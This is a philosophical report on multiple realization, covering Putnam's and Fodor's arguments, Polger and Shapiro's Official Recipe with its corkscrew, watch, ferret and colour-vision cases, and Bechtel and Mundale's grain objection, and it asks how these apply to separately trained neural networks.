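# Genuine and trivial multiple realization in trained neural networks

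## Multiple realization and the ways trained networks vary

Multiple realization occurs when different kinds of thing at a lower level of description bring about the same kind of thing at a higher level. Philosophers call the lower-level thing in each case the realizer. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives memory as an example: humans remember with a hippocampus, and bees with mushroom bodies, which are a very different brain structure.

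Artificial neural networks raise the same issue in a form that is easier to study. Two networks trained on the same task can give the same answers even though almost all their internal values differ. They may solve the task by different methods, or the differences may be trivial. Deciding which requires an account of what makes one realizer different in kind from another. Philosophers have argued over that since the 1960s, mostly with animals in mind.

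### Pain, hunger and money

Multiple realization entered philosophy as an objection to the mind–brain identity theory of the 1950s, which held that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, as water is H2O. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Hilary Putnam (1975) argued that if pain is a physical-chemical state, that state must occur in mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials when they are in pain. It must also be physically impossible in any creature that cannot feel pain. Putnam granted that evolution might have produced such a state, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals are nearly identical in structure even though they evolved from different kinds of cells. But he thought this an ambitious hypothesis, and because the theory covers every kind of mental state, a single counterexample would refute it. For example, the theory fails if a hungry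 octopus and a hungry mammal are in different physical-chemical states. An identity theorist could still call "this state or that one" a single brain state, but Putnam dismissed that move as ad hoc.

Putnam himself proposed that pain is a functional state. Such a state is defined by its place in a table that lists, for every combination of internal state and sensory input, the probability of each next state and each movement. The table doesn't specify what the states are made of, so an octopus and a human could satisfy the same one with quite different brains. Putnam had no measurements of octopus hunger, only the judgment that it was overwhelmingly probable that it differed physically from human hunger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* separates multiple realizability, the possibility of different realizers, from multiple realization, their actual existence.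 Imagined cases, such as a Martian with green slime for a brain, bear only on the possibility.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from psychology to every science other than basic physics. His main example was money. Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good, is about monetary exchanges, some of which involve strings of wampum, others dollar bills, and others a signature on a cheque. Fodor accepted that each exchange is a physical event, but doubted that the exchanges together form a kind that is useful in physics. A physical description that covered them all would be a long list joined by "or", and it would be astonishing if that list appeared in a law of physics. Each science sorts things into its own kinds, and the kinds needed in economics cut across those needed in physics. Economists could rid their laws of exceptions by recognizing a separate kind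 of money for each physical form, but they would then have no general laws to state.

Many readers took this to justify studying the higher level on its own. In an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, a pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials a 9 and then a 1. Anyone who knows the emergency number can predict that the next digit will be 1. A record of the pedestrian's neurons and muscles is a poor basis for that prediction, because people can learn the number and press a key in countless ways that may have nothing in common physiologically. If the useful generalization holds across all the realizers, the details of any one realizer seem unnecessary. According to Polger, a core motive for such arguments was to keep psychology an independent discipline, and the strongest versions held that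 cognitive science neither can nor should look to neuroscience for guidance.

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, brought the debate to modern neural networks and argued against that last step. They accept that if many kinds of physical state can realize a mental kind, the mental kind is not identical to any one of them. But they deny that researchers can therefore ignore the physical states when trying to find out what the mental kinds are. They illustrate this with chess. To a player who knows the rules, it makes no difference whether the pawns are plastic pieces or icons on a screen. But appearance matters to an onlooker who has to work out the rules by watching, because the matching size and shape of the front-row pieces is a good clue that they all move alike. A game played with coconuts might offer no such clue, but the clue is still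 useful in games that do offer it.

McGrath and Russin directed the chess argument against Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument that neural networks are at best implementations of a classical symbolic system and therefore of no interest to psychology. They also called deep networks the most plausible man-made realizers of human mental capacities so far, but left it to later work to show that any particular network is one. They compared brains with machines, but the chess argument seems at least as strong for comparisons between networks, since there too nobody knows the rules in advance, and an observer can read every weight and repeat the training.

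### What training leaves to chance

A neural network is in effect a very long arithmetical formula, made up of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. Training usually starts with random weights. It runs examples through the formula, measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones (the loss), and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough repetitions, the outputs are mostly right. The programmer chooses the shape of the formula and the data but doesn't supply a method for doing the task, so any method the network uses has to be found by examining the trained weights.

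Networks trained on the same task can vary in several ways, and this report calls them all network variants. The smallest change is to the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training runs of small language models in which those choices were the starting weights and the order of the data. There were five runs with both varying, five with only the starting weights varying, and five with only the data order varying. The standard deviation of the final loss was about 0.008 when both varied and above 0.007 when only one did, so either source of randomness alone is enough to produce nearly the whole spread.

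Changing a layer's width changes its number of units, which makes comparison awkward because the units in a layer of 100 can't be paired one-to-one with those in a layer of 200. Changing the architecture goes further, altering which operations the network contains and how they connect, so a step one network can perform may have no direct counterpart in another.

How alike are variants in what they do? van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, assembled ten training runs at each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with only the seed differing within a size. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds; two of the fifty runs stood out, both at the largest size. Agreement on individual answers was much looser. The team measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree no more than chance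 would produce and 1 when they agree completely:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. If chance alone would produce agreement on a quarter of the questions, the runs gave the same answer on roughly five questions in eight. Two runs can therefore earn the same score without computing the same function. The philosophical question in its clean form requires variants that share a behaviour, and small networks trained on small mathematical tasks come much closer to meeting this requirement than language models do.

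### Two questions about sorting a list

The behaviour in question is the task function: the mapping from inputs to outputs that a network computes, whatever happens in between. An algorithm is the sequence of intermediate steps that computes this mapping. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two ways of sorting a list, bubble sort and merge sort. Bubble sort passes along the list, swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats until a pass produces no swap. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and then combines the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Both turn (3, 1, 2) into (1, 2, 3) and agree on every other list, but their intermediate steps have little in common. On a badly scrambled list of a thousand items, bubble sort can need about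 half a million comparisons, while merge sort needs around ten thousand.

*Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010) describes two programmers, Ann and Bob, who both write merge sort. Suppose Ann writes in Python and Bob in C. Their programs would share almost no lines of text, but both would halve the list, sort the halves and merge them. Most people would say Ann and Bob had written the same algorithm, and *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) treats this as an intuition that any formal definition of an algorithm ought to capture.

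Applied to networks, the example raises two separate questions. The first is whether networks that compute the same function use different algorithms, as when one program uses bubble sort and another uses merge sort. The second is whether different arrangements of weights carry out the same algorithm, as Ann's and Bob's programs do. These questions are easily confused. Someone who finds different weights in two networks that give identical answers may report that the networks have found different solutions, although they could be running the same algorithm. The opposite mistake is to infer a common algorithm from identical answers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion over whether networks converge on common solutions to comparisons that mix levels of abstraction.

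These levels come from the vision scientist David Marr (1982), who explained them with a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the machine does and why. The register adds because addition is the right way to combine prices. The algorithmic level covers how it adds, including how it represents the numbers. A typical register uses ordinary digits, starts from the right and carries. The implementation level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as the register, though the two have nothing physical in common. "Computational" is a confusing name for the level that leaves out how the computing happens, so this report uses "task function" for the part of that level that matters here. A network's weights are numbers that can run on any suitable chip, so when comparing networks we treat the arrangement of weights, rather than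 the chip, as the implementation.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, express Marr's scheme as a pair of mappings, which for networks come out as

g: arrangements of weights → algorithms

h: algorithms → task functions

Each mapping is many-to-one. Whether one task function has several algorithms is a question about h, and whether one algorithm has several arrangements of weights is a question about g. Answering one question does not answer the other. There is little doubt that g is many-to-one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that, within a fixed architecture, many configurations of weights fit the same account of what the network is doing. For h, the distinction between realizability and realization matters again. Several algorithms for sorting exist, but only experiments can settle whether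 training ever arrives at more than one of them. Behaviour alone may provide a hint because, as Marr observed of vision, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits.

### If every difference counted

All this assumes that one can tell a difference in kind from a mere difference, which is hard to do with neural networks. Swapping two units in the same layer of a trained network, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but leaves every output exactly the same. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings. One common type of unit passes positive sums on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling everything that feeds such a unit and halving the weights on its output also leaves the network's outputs unchanged. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) cites this kind of reordering and rescaling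 among the simple symmetries that make it almost always impossible to recover a network's structure from its input–output behaviour.

If each of these counted as a new realizer, every task function that any network has computed would have millions of realizers. Nobody would need an experiment to know this, because any two separately trained networks differ in some weight. Multiple realization would then be trivial. Chandaria and colleagues come close to accepting this, though they do not present it as a problem. On their account, multiple realizability is part of what it means to describe a system at a coarser grain. That may be right about their mappings. But then to say that several networks realize one algorithm in different ways is only to report that somebody has chosen to ignore some details, whereas Putnam's claim about octopuses was supposed to be a discovery.

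Ignoring all differences is no better. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes both extremes for computer programs. If no two programs count as the same, each program is its own algorithm. If programs count as the same whenever they compute the same function, there is only one algorithm for sorting, and bubble sort and merge sort are both that algorithm. Fodor gave part of an answer in 1974, when he remarked that events of one psychological kind need to share only the properties that determine which psychological kind they belong to. He did not say how different their other properties must be for the realizers to differ in kind.

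In *On Multiple Realization* (2017), published on the Blog of the APA, Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro hold that anyone who uses multiple realization to argue against mind–brain identity must explain which similarities and differences count. They test for multiple realization by checking whether the realizers differ in the factors that make them members of the shared kind. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale had earlier raised the worry that many supposed cases arise only because people describe the higher level coarsely and the lower level finely.

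## Polger and Shapiro's test: which differences between realizers count

The test grew out of Shapiro's 2000 paper *Multiple Realizations*, which poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks that one kind of thing can have several kinds of realizer. Polger and Shapiro's later test keeps half of that argument and drops most of the rest.

### Shapiro's dilemma

Some of a corkscrew's properties enable it to pull corks, and Shapiro calls these causally relevant. Its colour isn't one of them. As Weiskopf lays out the argument in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, two devices that do the same job, such as two corkscrews, either share their causally relevant properties or they don't.

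Suppose two corkscrews are the same model and pull corks in the same way, but one is steel and the other aluminium. Shapiro holds that these are not two ways of being a corkscrew, because the difference in metal has no bearing on how either one gets the cork out.

Now suppose two realizers have different causal powers. A waiter's corkscrew has a single hinged lever that rests on the rim of the bottle. A winged corkscrew has two arms that rise as the screw goes in, which the user then presses down. Shapiro held that things belong to different scientific kinds when they have different causal powers and support different generalizations. On that view the two corkscrews belong to different kinds, so there is no single kind that they realize in two ways.

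If both halves of the argument are sound, nothing ever has multiple realizers. The half about the waiter's and winged corkscrews is weaker, because it assumes that things which do the same job by different means have nothing else of scientific interest in common. Shapiro defended this assumption with the example of eyes. The camera eyes of mammals and the compound eyes of insects are both organs for seeing, but that is true by definition, and he thought there was nothing more to say about eyes in general. He still found the category useful for organizing research, since comparing the two helps biologists work out which features of the camera eye matter for vision. Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, replied that this usefulness isn't enough for people who want psychology and biology to be independent sciences. They want kinds that explain things, and a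 category like this only collects things that need explaining.

Rosenberg also expected causally different realizers to be everywhere in biology. Natural selection favours variants for their effects, so it doesn't favour one structure over another with the same effects, and given enough time it will probably fill any useful role in more than one way. For example, most organisms store hereditary information in DNA, some viruses store it in RNA, and prions, the proteins that cause mad cow disease, pass on their shape without any nucleic acid. This argument makes different realizers likely, but it doesn't show that they form a kind, because they may have nothing in common beyond the role they fill.

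Weiskopf addressed that problem by separating properties from kinds. Almost any meaningful description picks out a property, including "being five feet from the Eiffel Tower". Kinds are rarer, because their members must reliably share a cluster of further properties, and some principle or mechanism must explain why they do. So to find out whether eyes form a kind, we have to look for what differently built eyes have in common besides seeing.

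His example is the horseshoe crab. Primates, cats and horseshoe crabs all see Mach bands, which are illusory light and dark stripes at the ends of a gradual change in brightness. The standard explanation is lateral inhibition, in which a strongly stimulated cell in the eye dampens its neighbours' signals and so sharpens contrast. In the crab's eye, which has about a thousand light-gathering units, this happens through a loose tangle of branching fibres, with histamine as the chemical messenger. In a mammal's retina, it seems to start with horizontal cells, which have highly specific connections, depend on a different messenger and are electrically linked to one another. By the usual standards of neuroscience these are different mechanisms, and a surgeon could not swap one for the other. Yet both produce Mach bands, and the definition of an eye does not imply that they should.

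Weiskopf admits that the standard explanation of Mach bands may be wrong. In that case he would lose his best evidence, though the two eyes would still sharpen contrast by different means. In a 2004 book, Shapiro had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from lateral inhibition. He reasoned that if it keeps evolving, there may be very few ways to build a visual system. Weiskopf replied that the constraint is on what the parts do, and quite different parts can meet it. Engineers have built silicon retinas that perform lateral inhibition without neurotransmitters.

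The example shows that different causal powers don't rule out a common kind, so whether a particular group of realizers forms a kind has to be settled case by case. Shapiro seems to have come to accept this. According to Godman's review, insect and mammal eyes count as a real case of multiple realization in *The Multiple Realization Book*, which Shapiro wrote with Polger.

### The Official Recipe

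Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), set out four conditions that they call the Official Recipe. The conditions refer to two taxonomies, S1 and S2, where a taxonomy is a scheme by which a science or model sorts things into kinds. Things of types A and B are multiple realizers of a kind if:

- (i) S1 puts the As and the Bs in the same kind;
- (ii) S2 puts them in different kinds;
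- (iii) the factors behind their separation in S2 are among the factors behind their grouping in S1;
- (iv) the relevant differences between them in S2 are distinct from the variation that S1 already allows within the kind.

Having two taxonomies makes the dilemma much less serious, because two things can be the same kind in one taxonomy and different kinds in the other, which would be a contradiction within a single taxonomy. In an example from Polger and Shapiro's post on the Blog of the APA, digital and analogue watches are the same kind of thing to someone distinguishing watches from toasters, but different kinds to a jeweller who has to repair them.

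Corkscrews illustrate what conditions (iii) and (iv) add. Levin (2016), in a review of *The Multiple Realization Book*, reports the book's definition of a corkscrew as something that removes a cork by means of a screw that the user twists into the cork and opposing forces on the cork and the bottle. A waiter's corkscrew with a red handle and one with a blue handle are both corkscrews, and a catalogue might well list them separately. But they fail condition (iii), because colour has nothing to do with what makes them corkscrews.

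If the two handles differ slightly in length, the pair passes condition (iii), because length affects how a corkscrew pulls corks. But the pair fails condition (iv), because we expect small differences in handle length among waiter's corkscrews.

A waiter's corkscrew and a double-lever (winged) corkscrew meet all four conditions. They differ in how they apply force to the cork and the bottle, and applying that force is part of what makes each of them a corkscrew. This is also a different kind of difference from a few millimetres in handle length.

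The book's watch example works the same way. A mechanical watch gets its energy from winding and releases it through an escapement, a catch that lets the gears advance one tick at a time. A quartz watch gets its energy from a battery, and a vibrating crystal controls its movement. Any watch keeps time by supplying and controlling energy, so this difference is relevant. An hourglass fails condition (i) because it isn't enough like a watch to count as one.

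Two spring-driven watches, one running slow and the other fast, are a harder case. Their springs differ slightly in length, and this difference is relevant because the spring is part of the timekeeping mechanism. Shapiro still does not count them as different realizers, because the difference only makes one watch slower than the other, and running a little slow or fast is ordinary variation among watches. Weiskopf quotes an earlier version of condition (iv), from a 2009 paper by Polger, in which the S2 differences had to be "greater than" the individual differences in S1. The 2016 version has "distinct from", which is vaguer but suits the watches better. The difference between the springs is ruled out mainly because it only produces variation that S1 already allows, and less because it is small.

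Even sympathetic readers disagree about which condition rules out which case. Godman puts the colour of a watch under condition (iv), whereas Polger and Shapiro put the colour of a corkscrew under condition (iii). Levin says steel and aluminium corkscrews don't count because either type of corkscrew can be made of either metal, which sounds like a point about variation rather than relevance. The disagreement does little harm in examples this easy, because the verdicts are the same.

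The test is deliberately strict because Polger and Shapiro start from what they call a job description, which says that multiple realization must, at least at first sight, be an obstacle to identifying mental kinds with brain kinds. Their companion post, *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, gives the example of two crows whose wings have different numbers of feathers. Such variation is common and doesn't threaten anyone's theory.

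### Ferrets that see with their auditory cortex

Polger and Shapiro apply their recipe to a famous ferret experiment published in 2000. Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur surgically rerouted nerve fibres carrying signals from the ferrets' right visual field, so that the signals reached the auditory cortex. The ferrets had learned to respond one way to a sound and another way to a light. When a light appeared in the right visual field, they gave the response for light. They could also make out gratings, the striped patterns used to test eyesight.

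This looks like an ideal case of one capacity with two realizers, because the two areas normally have very different layouts. Visual cortex has a two-dimensional map of the retina and columns of cells tuned to lines of a particular orientation. Auditory cortex has no such columns, and its map of the inner ear has only one dimension.

Polger and Shapiro reject the case on two grounds, which Fang (2018) quotes at length in *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology*. First, the rewired ferrets missed fainter and finer gratings that normal ferrets could detect, so Polger and Shapiro doubt that the two groups have the same visual capacity, which condition (i) requires. Second, the rewired auditory cortex had developed columns of orientation-sensitive cells and horizontal connections between regions, as visual cortex does, although its orientation maps were much sparser. On this account the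 rewired ferret is much like the slow watch, because its auditory cortex could process images only so far as it had come to resemble visual cortex, and it performed worse where it still differed.

The argument from poor eyesight is hard to accept. Godman objects that if sameness of kind required identical performance, psychologists could hardly study working memory, since people's scores vary. Fang makes the same point by noting that an elderly or short-sighted ferret would struggle with fine gratings but would not therefore have a new kind of capacity. Condition (iv) itself presupposes that members of a kind differ.

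Fang also argues that the rewired cortex is a neural kind of its own. It falls between normal auditory and normal visual cortex in how strongly its cells cluster and how large the clusters are. Fang reasons that if being in between were a reason to class it with visual cortex, it would be an equally good reason to class it with auditory cortex, and all three would collapse into one kind.

That doesn't seem to follow. The rewired cortex may fall between the other two on those measures, but it has orientation columns like visual cortex and unlike normal auditory cortex, which is a reason to class it with visual cortex. A third kind would also have to pass condition (iv), so its peculiar layout would need effects beyond poorer eyesight. Fang notes that clustering generally influences how a network of cells works with other networks. This could be such an effect, but Fang makes the point about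 networks in general and doesn't present it as a finding about ferrets.

Even if the ferrets are not a case of multiple realization, Fang's larger claim could still be right. Fang accepts the recipe, disputing only how rarely it is satisfied in nature, and offers enzymes and respiration as further cases. Kenneth Aizawa, a philosopher who has long argued that multiple realization is common, made a related complaint in the comments under Polger and Shapiro's post. He argued that ferrets have faced little evolutionary pressure to cope with such surgery, so their imperfect recovery shows little about biology in general. He suggested looking instead at cases where an animal has to keep something constant as it grows. For example, the reflex that keeps images steady on the retina when the head moves has to keep working as the head gets bigger.

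Polger and Shapiro conceded that unrepresentative examples would weaken their case, though they said they had discussed others. They also doubted that anyone had ever thought this kind of compensation a barrier to reducing one science to another. If it isn't such a barrier, it isn't multiple realization in their sense. Which differences count therefore depends largely on what the concept of multiple realization is used for. Someone who wants to know whether a discovery about one system will hold for another might care a good deal about how the reflex adjusts.

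### Splitting the kind

Memory is a harder case for Polger and Shapiro than the ferrets because it occurs in different species. Sea slugs, mice and humans all remember things, but with very different nervous systems. According to Levin, Polger and Shapiro grant that it would be difficult to fit all these realizers into one type of neural state. They instead treat "memory" as an umbrella term for several related psychological states, each of which only some of these animals have, and hold that the physical differences between the animals line up with differences between the states. Slug memory and human memory would then fail condition (i), because they would not belong to the same class in a properly done psychology.

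This move is known as kind-splitting. Jaegwon Kim and David Lewis had earlier suggested splitting pain this way, into human pain, octopus pain and so on. The move is suspicious because anyone can use it against any example. It can also leave a science without its general laws, as in Fodor's example of money.

Polger and Shapiro therefore need grounds for splitting a kind beyond the discovery that it has different realizers. They appeal to scientific practice, saying that researchers already recognize psychological differences among at least some of these processes and that the differences help to explain things. Levin thinks this is a good defence in principle. Opponents can also check it against actual cases. In *How Multiple Realization is Possible*, a 2013 conference paper, Aizawa describes a case in which vision scientists could have split a kind to match its realizers but didn't. In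 a 2024 encyclopedia entry, Polger calls memory "probably multiply realizable", which fits poorly with the book.

### Necessary, sufficient or both

In their summary of the book on the philosophy blog Brains, Polger and Shapiro write that A and B are multiple realizers if they meet the recipe's four conditions. Taken literally, that "if" makes the conditions sufficient but leaves open what to conclude when a case fails one. Aizawa wondered in the comments whether it was a typo, since Polger and Shapiro mostly use the recipe to rule examples out. For instance, they reject the slow and fast watches for failing condition (iv), which is a good reason only if that condition is necessary.

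Shapiro answered that he and Polger meant the conditions to be jointly sufficient. He was also willing to call each one necessary, but warned that "Tom might not be so bold". In a later joint reply, the two agreed that meeting the conditions is both necessary and sufficient for being evidence of multiple realization as they currently understand it. They added that they sometimes hedge in case somebody persuades them to add another condition. Baysan's *Review of Polger & Shapiro's The Multiple Realization Book* also reads the recipe as "if and only if".

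Aizawa also asked whether A and B are supposed to be kinds or individual things that belong to kinds, and the answer was less definite. Shapiro's first reply suggested kinds, but the joint replies referred to individuals that one taxonomy groups together and another separates. Aizawa (2022), in *Polger and Shapiro on realization and multiple realization*, later argued that both conceptions of realization face serious objections, whether it is an individual or a kind that belongs to the realized kind. The question matters less in practice, but a person applying the recipe still has to say which features make something an A or a B, since two individuals will always differ in some way.

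### Who chooses the taxonomies?

Levin likes Polger and Shapiro's recipe but worries that the way they apply it makes identities between mental and neural kinds too easy to establish. They treated the rewired and normal ferrets as having the same type of neural state because the cells were arranged similarly in both. Levin asks whether this similarity is physical or concerns what the parts do. If it concerns what they do, the ferrets might share a function but have different physical realizers after all.

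Levin's more radical example is machine minds. Polger and Shapiro say it begs the question to assume that a machine psychologically like us must have processing units that differ relevantly from human brains. Levin replies that if silicon circuits can be relevantly similar to a brain, the standard for similarity is so liberal that the case begins to look like multiple realization. She also quotes a line from the book in which Polger and Shapiro claim only that the best overall account of mind and brain makes important use of identities. With this weaker claim, they have to win fewer cases, but it remains open how abstract a description can become before it no longer describes the realizers.

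Aizawa's complaint concerns human colour vision. Two men who pass the standard test for colour blindness can have different versions of the red-sensitive protein in their eyes, one with the amino acid serine at position 180 and the other with alanine. The two proteins absorb light slightly differently. Aizawa (2022), in *The multiple realization of human color vision revisited*, counts their absorption properties as different realizers of normal colour vision. Polger and Shapiro count them as individual variation, which condition (iv) excludes. Their view has some support, since a finer test shows that men with different versions of the protein match colours slightly differently.

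Aizawa responds that Polger and Shapiro have picked the wrong S2, because they suppose that some taxonomy sorts people by the peak sensitivity of their pigments, whereas vision scientists sort the pigments. He adds that the ban on individual differences follows from Polger and Shapiro's own theory of realization, so it isn't neutral. He also offers a case that condition (iv) may not exclude. Transducin, a protein that acts after the pigment has absorbed light, has known mutations that probably change how it binds to other molecules. On Aizawa's account, these changes have no effect on which colours a person can tell apart. If he is right, the mutations cause no variation in colour discrimination, so the comparison with slow and fast watches doesn't hold.

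More broadly, Polger and Shapiro complain that Aizawa and his collaborator Carl Gillett find far too many realizers. Aizawa answers that common things needn't be trivial. Sexual reproduction, for example, is very common among organisms, and evolutionary biologists still think it needs explaining.

Gillett argued in 2003 that steel and aluminium corkscrews realize the capacity to remove corks differently, because the properties of the metal's atoms make a corkscrew rigid. He did not count every difference in composition. A trace element that only gave the metal a yellow tinge, for example, would be irrelevant. His disagreement with Shapiro seems to be about what an explanation of the corkscrew should cover. The metal is irrelevant if the explanation covers only how the levers transmit force, but it matters if the explanation also has to cover why they don't bend.

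Polger and Shapiro deny that we can freely choose the taxonomies on which the verdict depends. Taxonomies come with the explanations and models that scientists actually use, and these provide a way to find out which differences matter that isn't ad hoc. Baysan quotes their remark that the question of multiple realization is "always specific and contrastive". One asks whether a kind in one science has different realizers according to another, and the answer may change with the sciences. Aizawa also ties claims of multiple realization to particular levels, so differences among potassium atoms wouldn't show that a mental state has different realizers in physiology. Weiskopf asks for lower-level kinds that researchers have independent reasons to find interesting. None of these views so far requires the two taxonomies to be equally fine-grained. *Multiple realization and the commensurability of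 taxonomies* (2019) argues that Shapiro's test of relevance is easy to mistake for Bechtel and Mundale's requirement about grain, but that the two diverge.

### The recipe in terms of networks

For trained networks, A and B are classes of network variants rather than single networks, because any two networks will differ in some weight. The members of each class must share some feature that the members of the other class lack.

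S1 can group the variants by task function or by algorithm, and these options match the two questions about sorting a list. If S1 groups them by task function, S2 separates them by their internal steps, as a programmer would separate bubble sort from merge sort. If the resulting classes satisfy the recipe, one task function has more than one algorithm. If S1 groups the variants by algorithm, the networks already share the steps that define the algorithm, so S2 has to separate them by the smaller steps with which their circuits (the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour) carry these out. If those classes satisfy the recipe, one algorithm has more than one kind of realizer. Knowing that networks compute doesn't settle either question. In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro (2023) deny that a computational mind would obviously have multiple realizers.

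Condition (iii) requires that the internal steps that separate the classes help to produce what the classes share. Activity that can change without affecting any output does not count, just as the colour of a tool's handle does not. Researchers can test for this by altering the activity and running the network again, which is much easier than doing a comparable experiment on an animal's brain.

Condition (iv) requires comparing the differences between classes with the differences within each class. If the internal difference between two classes only gives one of them a slightly higher error rate, it resembles the difference between the springs of the slow and fast watches. If the classes give different answers on some inputs, a critic can try to split the task function, as Polger and Shapiro split memory.

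S2 is likely to cause the most trouble. Watchmakers have an established way of classifying watches, and neuroscientists have one for many types of cell. Researchers have no agreed list of the internal steps a network can take, so they have to identify the steps while also deciding which ones differ in kind. Polger and Shapiro's appeal to existing scientific practice therefore helps less here than it does with eyes or memory. Levin's worry also applies, because describing a network's internal steps already involves describing what its parts do, and that description can be more or less abstract.

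## Bechtel and Mundale's objection: describing both levels at the same grain

A description is coarse-grained when it groups many things together and fine-grained when it separates them, so "animal" is coarser than "octopus". In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) argued that multiple realization looks plausible largely because philosophers describe minds coarsely and brains finely. They developed the argument in a 1999 article with the same main title, and most of their critics respond to that version.

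### Hunger in humans and octopuses

Putnam thought that a hungry human and a hungry octopus share a mental state but almost certainly differ in their brain states. Bechtel and Mundale's objection runs roughly as follows:

1. Human and octopus hunger are the same state only on a very abstract description, such as "whatever makes an animal look for food". The two animals eat different foods and look for them in different ways.
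2. Philosophers who say that the two brain states differ are using a much finer description.
3. Anyone who sorts minds coarsely and brains finely will find several brain states for one mental state, whatever the animals are like.
4. With a coarse grain on both sides, the brain states also fall into one kind, as activity in corresponding brain areas.
5. With a fine grain on both sides, human and octopus hunger are different mental states, and each has its own brain state.

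Mental kinds and brain kinds match one to one when both are described at the same grain, whether coarse or fine. The grain can be arbitrarily fine, even fine enough to distinguish one person's mental states at different times.

Philosophers may well have switched grains without noticing, but matching the grains wouldn't necessarily produce a one-to-one mapping. Bechtel and Mundale's claim that it would is a prediction about what research will find, and they word it cautiously. They say that when a difference in brain activity seems to make no mental difference, the usual reason is that nobody has described the mental state finely enough, which allows for exceptions.

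Bechtel and Mundale argue that a functionalist can't avoid the problem by defining mental states by their inputs and outputs, because these can also be described at different grains. For example, the behavior caused by the belief that it is about to rain might be described broadly as "avoiding getting wet" or narrowly as "looking for an umbrella."

Dividing hunger into human hunger and octopus hunger is kind-splitting, and on its own it would be as suspect as splitting pain by species. Bechtel and Mundale's version is more even-handed because they equally accept treating hunger as a single kind, as long as brain states are grouped just as coarsely.

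Bechtel and Mundale also complain that philosophers ask whether two states are the same without saying for what purpose. Human and octopus hunger may count as the same state in a study of what makes animals look for food, but as different states in a study of how they catch it. The purpose determines the appropriate grain, and Bechtel and Mundale advise using the same grain to compare minds as to compare brains.

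### What brain maps are based on

Bechtel and Mundale call the philosophers' "brain state" something of a fiction. The closest thing in neuroscience is activity in a particular brain area, so whether neuroscientists group brain states coarsely enough to match psychological states depends a good deal on how they draw the boundaries between areas.

Early in the 20th century, Korbinian Brodmann divided the human cortex into 47 areas based on the types of cell and the thickness of the cell layers. He studied 55 species from 11 orders of mammals and gave the same number to what he took to be the same area in each. His criteria were anatomical, but he wrote that his ultimate goal was a theory of function, and he mapped differences between cells because he thought they were likely to matter for function.

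Later maps relied on function more directly. In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David van Essen distinguished 32 areas in the macaque monkey's visual cortex, where Brodmann had distinguished three. Cell structure helped to identify only a minority of them. Their orderly maps of the visual field helped to identify about half, and their connections with other areas helped to identify nearly all. How an area maps the visual field and what it connects to both affect how it handles information.

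Other methods also assume that brains are alike. In the 19th century, Paul Broca studied a patient who had lost his speech after damage to the left frontal lobe. Since then, researchers have used damage in one person's brain to infer what the same area does in everyone else's. Many have also damaged animals' brains and applied the results to humans. Because brain imaging is so noisy, researchers fit many people's scans to a common set of coordinates and average them. Bechtel and Mundale argue that if brains differed as much as multiple realization suggests, averaging their scans would leave little signal.

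In Bechtel and Mundale's most persuasive example, research on the brain led to the division of a psychological capacity. In the early 1980s Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin used the effects of brain damage in monkeys to separate two visual pathways, one for properties of an object such as its colour and shape, and one for its location. Monkeys with damage to the location pathway couldn't use a landmark to choose where to respond. At this finer grain there are two capacities with one pathway each, where "seeing" might have looked like one capacity with two realizers. Bechtel and Mundale doubt that anyone would have proposed the division from behaviour alone. They also admit that it is too simple, because later work found many connections between the pathways. Still, the monkeys' different deficits are a reason to split the capacity, and this reason doesn't depend on wanting to avoid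 multiple realization.

Polger and Shapiro trace this reasoning to the philosopher Berent Enç, who argued in 1983 that as psychology and neuroscience develop together, their terms will almost inevitably come to apply to the same things.

### The same place, built differently

Aizawa (2009) challenged the brain-mapping argument in *Neuroscience and multiple realization*. His blog post *Brain lesions and multiple realization* gives a simple form of the objection, which is that a function can occur in the same place in every brain and still have several realizers. A car's tailpipe is always at the far end of the exhaust system, but manufacturers make tailpipes in many ways. Likewise, everyone might use the primary visual cortex, V1, for the same job while its cells are wired differently from person to person.

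Several commenters defended Bechtel and Mundale. One pointed out that neuroscientists define V1 partly by how its cells are organized, not by its location alone. If every V1 has the same organization, there is less room for different realizers inside it. Another said that neuroscientists define areas by what they do and how they do it. Aizawa answered that this makes the argument circular, because if V1 is defined as the area that performs a certain function, then V1 always performs that function by definition.

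A third commenter suggested that scientists often find out where something happens before they find out how. Researchers at the first stage needn't reject multiple realization, because they haven't yet studied anything that could reveal it. This seems to be the best interpretation of the lesion studies. Imaging has the same limitation, since averaged images can show that an area is active in most people without showing how its cells carry out the function.

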